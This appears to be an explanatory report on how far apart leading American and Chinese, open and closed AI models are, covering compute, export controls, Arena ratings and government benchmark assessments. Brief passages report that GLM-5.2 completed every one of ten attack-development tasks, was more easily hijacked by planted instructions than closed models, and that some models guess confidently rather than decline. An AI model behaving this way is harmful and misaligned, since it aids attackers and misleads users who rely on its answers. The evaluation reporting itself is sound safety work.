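# The performance gap between leading AI models and access to computing power under export controls

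## What frontier models are and why they need so much computing power

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, programs that take in and produce text and can now write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks with little supervision. About a dozen companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build models at or near the frontier. Building them takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of the most powerful of these chips to China. The question of how far apart the leading models are in ability has therefore become closely linked to the question of how much computing power (compute) each developer can get.

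### How developers make a model

A language model consists mainly of parameters, numbers that together determine its output for a given input. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. These start with random values. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer splits an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs them through the model. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually comes next more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because these all help predict text.

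Developers track progress with a number called the loss, which falls as predictions improve. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes loss as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model can compress the information in text.

A raw model continues whatever text it receives, which makes it a poor assistant. A second stage of training corrects this. Developers commonly show the model examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for results the developer wants. According to Kaplan, models learn in this stage to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful and honest.

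Inference means running the finished model. The parameters no longer change, but the model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the network. A model is trained once, while the computing power needed for inference grows with the number of users and the length of the answers. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, which makes their output much longer.

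### Counting the operations

A simple rule gives the compute that training takes, counted in arithmetic operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, explains where the 6 comes from. To process one token, the chip does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more operations, for a total of six. Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters to process each token. For those models, the rule counts only the active parameters.

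Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text requires 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ operations, or 9 × 10²⁴. The H800, a version of the H100 chip that the American firm Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of peak performance, according to Epoch AI. At 30%, training would take about 8.4 million chip-hours, or five weeks on 10,000 chips. It would cost about $17 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

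Epoch AI estimates that the 2017 model that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, took about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations to train. Grok-3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10²⁶ operations, more than ten million times as many.

Such estimates are uncertain because developers of closed models, which users can reach only through the owner's service, seldom publish the number of parameters or tokens. Epoch AI based its figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on second-hand reports, and it gives estimates of that kind a margin of about 31 times in either direction. Outsiders may also have generally guessed too high. Epoch AI extrapolated that about 30 models would have passed 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, but Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude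 models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer operations than that. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from Anthropic that the count includes reinforcement learning.

### Where the compute goes

At the prices used above, even a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost less than $200 million. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and the infrastructure around it in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The training run that produces a named model evidently accounts for a small part of this spending.

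Much of the rest goes on research. Before a final training run, a company tests ideas at smaller scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of their research and development compute spending three companies devoted to final runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on final runs. The proportion was 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that had just published accounts in order to list on the stock market.

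The MiniMax number is uncertain because about 40% of the company's estimated training compute comes from a rough guess about one video model. Without that model's family, the share drops to about 12%. The percentages also measure spending rather than computing operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because of failed jobs and waiting, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Still, companies of very different sizes in two countries show the same pattern. This matters for competition because, as Denain and Wu point out, a follower who already knows which ideas work could skip much of the exploration.

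Serving users takes the rest, and the share varies by company. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and $2.7 billion on inference that year. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that, by the company's own accounts, it spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. A developer that runs short of chips can therefore cut back by training a smaller model, testing fewer ideas, or turning customers away.

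Epoch AI compares the computing power of the leading American AI developers by converting their various chips into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. Its central estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 615,000 for xAI. The ranges are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI's capacity had grown about seventeenfold in two years, but Epoch AI separately estimates that the company was using only 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Cloud customers and the many other uses of AI inside large technology companies compete for the same chips.

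### What an AI chip does

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an AI chip contains thousands of small units that do this arithmetic in parallel. The chip's advertised speed is the number of operations it performs per second when every unit is busy. The model's parameters are stored in separate memory next to the processor and must reach the units before they can be used. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can move between memory and the processor each second.

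Of these limits, arithmetic speed usually matters more in training, because the chip processes many thousands of tokens together and uses each parameter it fetches from memory in many calculations. In inference for a single user, memory speed matters more. Suppose the model with 100 billion parameters stores each one in a single byte, and the chip reads 3 trillion bytes per second. Reading all the parameters to produce one token would take about 33 milliseconds. The H800, at full speed, would need only about 0.2 milliseconds for the 200 billion operations involved, so its processing units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Splitting the model across several chips shortens both times but doesn't change their ratio. Providers reduce this idle time by processing many users' requests together, so that reading the parameters once produces a token for each user.

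AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor, to supply it with data quickly. Connections between chips matter too, because no single chip can hold or train a frontier model. The H800 matches the H100 in peak arithmetic speed but moves data more slowly, so Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for it. Two chips with the same peak speed can perform quite differently in practice, which makes it hard to write a rule that restricts "powerful" chips.

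### Who builds the models and the chips

The table lists the main developers as of December 2026. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run.

| Developer | Country | Main models | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude | Closed |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT | Closed, apart from some smaller models |
| Google | United States | Gemini | Closed, apart from the smaller Gemma models |
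| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | United States | Grok | Closed, apart from some older versions |
| Meta | United States | Llama | Open for the Llama models |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek | Open |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi | Open |
| Z.ai | China | GLM | Open |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Mostly open |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao, Seed | Leading models closed |
| Mistral | France | Mistral | Many open |

Open and closed models now divide roughly along national lines, but this was not always so. In 2024 the open-weight model that came closest to the closed ones was Meta's Llama 3.1. By March 2026 it was Z.ai's GLM-5, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which used rankings from Arena, a website where users vote on models. Z.ai and Moonshot kept some of their earlier models closed before moving towards openness. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*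 (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) links the Chinese preference for open weights to the American restrictions, because a model that anyone can run and adapt locally becomes more valuable when access to foreign technology is uncertain. The paper's evidence shows that the two developments moved together but does not prove that one caused the other.

All these developers depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips. Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon, Google and AMD, according to its share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). But Nvidia's rivals mostly rely on the same manufacturer, the Taiwanese company TSMC. Three firms make nearly all high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest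 circuits. China's main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei, which designs the Ascend line of AI chips. Huawei's main manufacturer in China is SMIC, which has to work without ASML's most advanced machines.

Because several stages of the supply chain depend on only a few companies, a government with influence over those companies can restrict the supply of compute to a whole country. The United States has tried to do this since 2022. DeepSeek nevertheless trained V3 and R1, the models that made it known abroad, on H800 chips, which Nvidia had built to comply with the rules then in force.

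### Four questions and where they came from

Benaich (2024) reported in *State of AI Report 2024* that the performance of the leading laboratories was beginning to converge as the gap between GPT-4 and the rest closed. He wrote that language model researchers were prioritizing planning and reasoning, and that companies were exploring reinforcement learning among other methods. American sanctions were having "limited effects on Chinese labs' ability to produce capable models", because those laboratories had stockpiles, chips that the rules still allowed, smuggled chips and access through cloud services. The combined value of AI companies had reached $9 trillion in what he called a bull market. He also noted that models were getting cheaper and that it was still unclear whether the business could last.

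Nathan Benaich is a venture capitalist whose firm, Air Street Capital, published the report, so its choice of themes reflects an investor's interests. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a chapter of the AI Index, supports the report on convergence. It found that the leading models had drawn closer together by early 2025 and that Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones on several tests.

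The observations were also provisional when they appeared. OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, only weeks before, and *State of AI Report 2024* (2024), Air Street Press' own summary, already acknowledged that the convergence "was not to last". Two years later, all four observations are in question.

How close are the best models to one another in performance? How has the shift to reinforcement learning and reasoning changed how much compute developers need, what kind they need, and a follower's chances of catching up? Do export controls hold Chinese developers back? If several companies can offer nearly the same thing, what are investors paying for?

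If Chinese models trail the leading models by only a little, export controls may have failed, copying a leader may take far less compute than leading does, or the usual tests may miss a difference that matters in practice. The value of a company like Anthropic or OpenAI depends on which of these is true, because a lead that rivals can copy within months supports a lower valuation than one that rests on scarce chips. To find out which is true, researchers first have to estimate the size of the gap, and their estimates differ depending on how they measure it.

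## How a gap between AI models is measured

Researchers measure the gap between two models by the difference in their test scores, their ratings from user votes, or their scores on an index that combines many tests, or by how many months one model trails the other. Two models can look nearly equal by one of these measures and far apart by another.

### Scores on single tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. GPQA Diamond, for example, contains multiple-choice science questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. A model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right, and the gap between two models is the difference between their scores in percentage points.

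A model's score also depends on who runs the test. On practical tasks such as repairing software, the model works inside a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands, read the results and try again until it finishes or reaches its token limit. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), warns that the scores it reports on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, tend to be lower than other testers' scores. CAISI attributes this to differences in instructions, scaffolds and token limits. A developer's score and an outside tester's score on the same test are therefore not always comparable.

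The same gap in percentage points can also mean different things at different scores. A model that scores 50% makes 1.25 times as many errors as one that scores 60%, but a model that scores 89% makes eleven times as many as one that scores 99%. When the leading models get nearly everything right, the test is saturated and can no longer measure their further progress. Stanford HAI found that at the end of 2023 American models led Chinese ones by 17.5 percentage points on the general knowledge test MMLU and by 31.6 on the programming test HumanEval. A year later the leads were 0.3 and 3.7 points. Chinese models had to improve a great deal to narrow the gaps this much, but the leading models also had little room left to raise their scores.

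### Ratings from user votes

On Arena, the voting website, a user asks a question, receives answers from two anonymous models chosen at random, and votes for the better one. Arena took the idea of its ranking from the Elo system in chess, in which the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the first model's rating minus the second's. The chance is 50% when the ratings are equal, 64% with a lead of 100 points, and 91% with a lead of 400 points. Arena calculates the ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that finds the ratings under which users' votes would have been most probable.

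An Elo scale has no natural zero, because only the difference d appears in the formula and adding the same number to every rating changes none of the predictions. *Polyrating* (2024) calls this property shift-invariance and gives the example of raising all ratings for coding by 40 points, which leaves the fit equally good. Arena multiplies its results by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they resemble chess ratings, and describes this as "a purely cosmetic transformation".

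Votes also depend on what people ask, so a small Elo gap can exist alongside a large difference on difficult work. Suppose one question in ten is hard, and the stronger model wins 80% of the votes on those questions, while users can't tell the two models apart on the rest. The stronger model then wins 53% of all votes, a lead of only 21 Elo points.

Developers can also influence the ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some developers tested models privately on Arena and published only selected scores, and that owners of closed models received more of the site's data than open-source developers did. Choosing the best of several results inflates a score even if all the variants are equally good. With ten such variants and normally distributed measurement error, the best result will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. Arena defends its leaderboard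 as open to audit by anyone. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, it has published its ranking software and releases a fraction of its votes. Such an audit can confirm the arithmetic, but it would not by itself reveal how many unpublished variants a developer had tried.

### The 2.7% gap between the United States and China

The best-known recent estimate of the gap is based on Arena ratings. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reported that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the top American model leading by 2.7% in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower rating.

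Because the zero is arbitrary, this percentage means very little. If Arena added another 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would fall to 1.6%. If it left out the 1,000 points it already adds, the gap would rise to 8.4%. In all three cases d is 39, and the formula gives the American model a 55.6% chance of winning a vote. This supports the claim that users who compared the two models on their own questions slightly preferred the American one, which is a more modest claim than the one in the AI Index.

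The American lead did narrow on this measure. Arena (2026) put it at 29 points in May 2026, down from 278 points three years earlier, so the expected win rate fell from 83% to 54%. Some press coverage mixed two different measures. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) described a fall from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7%. The earlier numbers are differences in test scores from the end of 2023, and the 2.7% is a share of an Elo rating, so one can't be subtracted from the other.

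A second claim about the same ranking is wrong. UNU's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*, a summary on a United Nations University website, puts six companies within 25 Elo points of each other, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. If the best Chinese model was 39 points behind, no Chinese company can have been within 25. The AI Index says that four companies were that close: Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481). It also lists Alibaba at 1,449 and DeepSeek at 1,424, which puts them 54 and 79 points behind the leader. The error probably came from counting all six listed companies as part of the close group.

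The AI Index also states that American and Chinese models have traded places at the top several times since early 2025. Its own figures for February 2025 put DeepSeek's R1 at 1,400, five points below OpenAI's o1. That gap corresponds to a 50.7% win rate for o1, so the two models were nearly level, but these ratings do not show R1 ahead. Arena maintains that the United States "has never lost #1".

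### Putting many tests on one scale

Since any single test covers little and soon saturates, several organisations combine many tests into an index. A plain average works badly when different models have taken different tests, because a model that took only easy ones would come out too high. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human examinations, solves this by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. In the simplest version, which CAISI uses, the probability that a model solves a task is

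p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, with a task in place of the opponent. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole record of successes and failures. It can then estimate results for tasks a model never attempted, provided that the tests overlap enough. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which applied the method to 192 language models and more than 5,000 questions from safety tests, reports that 1 to 3% of the questions were enough to predict a model's performance.

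CAISI scales its scores so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a model solves 50% of the tasks in a set, its odds are 1 to 1. A model that scores 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 1 and solve about 91% of them. On harder tasks, where the weaker model solves only 10%, the stronger model would solve about 53%.

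Points on one index can't be converted to points on another at a fixed rate. Since January 2026, the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has been 8 points, about the distance from OpenAI's GPT-5 to its GPT-5.5. CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it judged similar to GPT-5, at 800. Roughly the same difference in ability is 8 points on Epoch's scale and 460 on CAISI's, and neither number can be compared directly with Arena's 39.

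An index also depends on its makers' choices. In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI gave equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and a different selection could have produced a different gap. The researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) that treating the gap as one "distance" hides which abilities the models have. The formula assumes a single ability, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at finding security holes gets an intermediate θ that doesn't accurately describe either skill.

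The method also does not solve saturation, because only tasks that a model sometimes fails can show how good it is. If a model solves every task, a higher θ always fits the record better than a lower one, so the estimate has no upper limit. On Stanford AIMS Lab's *Terminal-Bench* page, which analyzes a test of command-line work, this problem affects 22 of the 192 systems, whose answers were all right or all wrong.

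### GLM-5.2 on easy and hard tests

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much the choice of test matters. The Chinese company Z.ai released this open-weight model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July. The testers downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers, in the compressed form that Z.ai seems to offer its users. To rule out faults in their set-up, they reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and one mathematics test. They reached the American models through cloud services, and for the capability tests they used versions without the outer layer of safety filters, so that refusals would not lower the scores. For mathematics they used an instruction that Z.ai had written, because scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

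The table gives the results in per cent for GLM-5.2, for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and for GPT-5.5.

| Test | Subject | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 97.8 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 98.7 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 95.5 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
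| FrontierScience | Science | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (unpublished) | Software | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber security | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| ExploitBench | Cyber security | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 trails Mythos Preview by 1.5 points on GPQA Diamond, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.7 points, so it is not statistically significant. On PortBench, where a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, the gap is 38.4 points, with a standard error of about 5. Results from mathematics and GPQA Diamond alone would suggest that Z.ai had caught up.

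The gap is smaller on GPQA Diamond than on PortBench partly because GPQA Diamond scores are already close to the maximum. On PortBench, Mythos Preview's odds of success are about 5.6 times GLM-5.2's (a rough figure, because the test gives partial credit). If a single underlying ability determined scores on both tests, the same advantage would have given Mythos Preview about 98% on GPQA Diamond, but it scored 92.9%. Either some of the questions it missed are faulty, or GLM-5.2 is closer to the leaders in science than in software.

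Faulty questions limit how high models can score on many tests, but one widely repeated figure probably overstates the problem. Stanford HAI cites rates of invalid questions of up to 42%, for the arithmetic test GSM8K. Its chart labels this measure "Precision@50", which normally means the share of faulty questions among the 50 that a detection method ranks as most suspicious, not among all questions in the test.

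Another problem is contamination, in which public test questions end up in the training data and a model has partly memorized the answers. Developers can also train on tasks that closely resemble a well-known test. A model that had gained from either would do better on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, than on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, and GLM-5.2 fits that pattern. But PortBench is also harder for every model in the table. Both cyber security tests are public, and GLM-5.2 is far behind Mythos Preview on them as well, so a public test can still show a wide gap if it is hard enough.

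CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and its cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The overall estimate draws on 15 tests and 35 models. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

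The assessment also covered safety, but those results do not count toward the capability score. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused any of ten tasks that required developing a working attack. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. It resisted hijacking through planted instructions better than other open-weight models, but less well than closed American ones.

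### The dispute over private tests

Outsiders cannot repeat CAISI's runs on PortBench or check its tasks for errors. CAISI is also part of the US government, which is competing with China and has an interest in the result. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) raised more specific objections to the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro two months earlier. They attributed the large gap to three of the nine tests. CAISI had run only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on the DeepSeek model and estimated the rest, PortBench was private, and CAISI had scored the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

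The scores support their arithmetic. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 33 to 39 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on those three tests and no more than 7 behind on the other six. But four of those six, GPQA Diamond and the three mathematics tests, were close to saturation, with GPT-5.5 at 96% or higher, which leaves little room for a large gap to appear. By July, CAISI had run CTF-Archive-Diamond directly on GLM-5.2 and left ARC-AGI-2 out of its table, but the wide gaps on hard tests remained.

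Brand and Lambert also criticise the simple scaffold. Developers train their models to work in richer programs such as Claude Code, so a simple scaffold may understate what all of them can do. But better scaffolds would raise both American and Chinese scores, so it is unclear which way the gap would move. Brand believes that open models are closer to closed ones than Lambert does.

Tests are kept private because publishing the tasks would expose them to contamination. CAISI says it committed to its set of tests in advance and did not select them by their results. Other organisations' tests offer a partial check. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a longer lag on private tests from several independent operators than on public ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, which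 has its own cyber tests, places GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind. That range includes CAISI's estimate of four months for GLM-5.2.

The LessWrong analysis acknowledges that private tests also have biases. OpenAI paid for the mathematics test FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. Testers who want to protect their questions often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, whose faults can lower the scores. Both problems would make the gap look larger than it is. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running the models itself, but outsiders would need access to PortBench to determine whether its tasks are fair.

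### Points and months

The gap can be measured as a time lag, which avoids arbitrary units. The lag is the time between a model's release and the earlier release of a rival that was already as good. The LessWrong analysis sets thresholds on each test, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures the time from when the first closed model crosses a threshold to when an open-weight model does. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 crossed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

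This calculation gives the age of the closed models that today's best open-weight models have matched, and it leaves out thresholds that no open-weight model has yet reached. It doesn't measure how long followers will need to match today's leaders, which nobody can know until they have done it. Chance also affects the result, because the first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run. If a test includes more closed models than open ones, there are more chances for a closed model to have such a run, which lengthens the measured lag.

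Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* averages the gap over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it identifies the best open-weight model available and compares it with the past record of the best scores on Epoch's index. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reject a single continuous trend because each benchmark belongs to a particular era and stops being useful once models master it. They divide the history into three eras, early scaling, reasoning and agents, and measure how long open-weight models took in each era to match the closed model that began it.

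A gap in points is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed of progress. Suppose a follower is six months behind. If the leaders gain 10 points a month, the gap is 60 points. If progress doubles to 20 points a month, the gap grows to 120 points, even though the follower is still six months behind. If the follower then cut its lag to four months, the gap would be 80 points, which is still wider than the original 60 despite the shorter lag.

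The difference in ability matters more to someone choosing a model today, because it determines which tasks only the leading model can do. The lag is more useful to a company estimating how long its new product will stay ahead of cheaper rivals.

The distinction between a gap in points and a lag in time does not explain every disagreement. Brand and Lambert describe CAISI's results as showing a gap that widens over time, but they find a lag on Epoch AI's index that has stayed between roughly three and seven months since R1. Both findings could hold if progress were speeding up, because a constant lag would then produce a widening gap in points. But CAISI fits a straight line to each country's best models, which assumes a constant speed, and at a constant speed a widening gap in points also means a lengthening lag. The rest of the disagreement must come from which models and tests each group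 included and how it ran them.

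## How large the gaps between leading models are

During 2026, the leading American companies have been within weeks of one another on most general tests. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about three to seven months. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so estimates of the gap between the United States and China are similar, though some reach eight months. The gaps are larger on long and difficult tasks, especially in cyber security, than on general tests.

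### The leading American companies

Arena's users only slightly preferred some top American models over others in March 2026. Anthropic's model, in first place, scored 22 points higher than OpenAI's, in fourth, so it would win about 53% of votes between the two. It would win 51% against xAI's, which was second.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index can be used to compare three of these companies over time. The table gives the scores of their flagship models.

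| Company | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 150.0 | GPT-5.5: 158.2 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 146.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 156.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 144.7 | Claude Opus 4.7: 156.2 |

The gap between first and third place fell from 5.3 points to 2.0, or to 3.2 if GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger version of OpenAI's model, replaces GPT-5.5. Meta's closed model, Muse Spark, was not far behind at 155.1. Each May score has an error range about ten points wide, so there is stronger evidence that the companies were close together than for any particular order.

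The gap also shrank when measured in time. When Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in August 2025, OpenAI's o3 had held a higher score for nearly four months. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had held a higher score for eight weeks. The table leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model that only selected partners could use in May.

The order at the top changes often. In July 2026 the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, fitted trend lines to the Intelligence Index, which combines tests run by the company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic and OpenAI followed almost the same line, while Google had fallen behind the Chinese developers and its trend looked poor. A trend line for a single company rests on a handful of releases, though, so one new model can overturn it. In late October Artificial Analysis announced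 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon as "the new #1", and in November it ranked an OpenAI model second. By 3 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models on the same company's Progress Index with 368 points, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

Models with similar totals can also behave differently. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* page lists nine tests in the Intelligence Index, including AA-Omniscience, which covers factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis uses this test to calculate how often a model guesses when it can't answer a question correctly. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of such questions. In late October, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

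Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The one with a guessing rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers and declines to answer 16 questions, while the one with a rate of 4% gives about 2 wrong answers and declines to answer 38. A test that counts only correct answers would give both 60%. For someone who relies on the answers without checking them, the difference between 24 errors and 2 probably matters more than a few points on an index.

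### Open-weight models against closed ones

Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, calculates how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he counts back from the day its weights were released to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on the Progress Index. He uses this index because the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions, which makes old and new scores hard to compare.

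The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had been the first to reach, 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on 1 December. Ergo scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier, and by 3 December its lag was 177 days.

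Ergo, an American open-weight model, was about three months behind the leading Chinese model. If open-weight models trailed only because most of them came from China, Ergo should have been closer to the best models.

The difference of 84 days between Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which are only 14 points apart, is the time between Anthropic's releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The best score among closed models rises in steps, so a small change in an open-weight model's score can move it from one step to another. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored just below Fable 5, its lag on release could have been as long as 148 days instead of 64.

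Raschka's figures for the lag at release show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. A lag is shortest on the day of release, so an average over time, such as Epoch AI's, tends to be longer.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated in September 2026 that the best open-weight models were 4.4 months behind the best closed models. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla fitted a trend to data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks models can complete by the time a person would need for them. scaling01 estimates that this length doubles about every four months for software tasks. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means that the best closed models can handle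 tasks about twice as long as the best open-weight models can.

The same Mozilla report put the best open-weight model three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index, which makes the gap sound much smaller. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, has described the report as partly advocacy. But the report's estimate of the gap in months is close to the four months that Epoch AI found in May.

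### The gap in cyber security

Tests of hacking ability usually show a longer lag. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. The tasks had four levels of difficulty. A person with a technical background could solve the 18 easiest, while the 8 hardest needed more than ten years of experience in cyber security. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it at all four levels. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

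AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks, where an attack requires many steps in the right order. On one network, "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose lag on this network must have been longer than seven months.

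AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap appears to have narrowed. It thinks its testing slightly underestimates open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen, but GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models released before then. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those advances.

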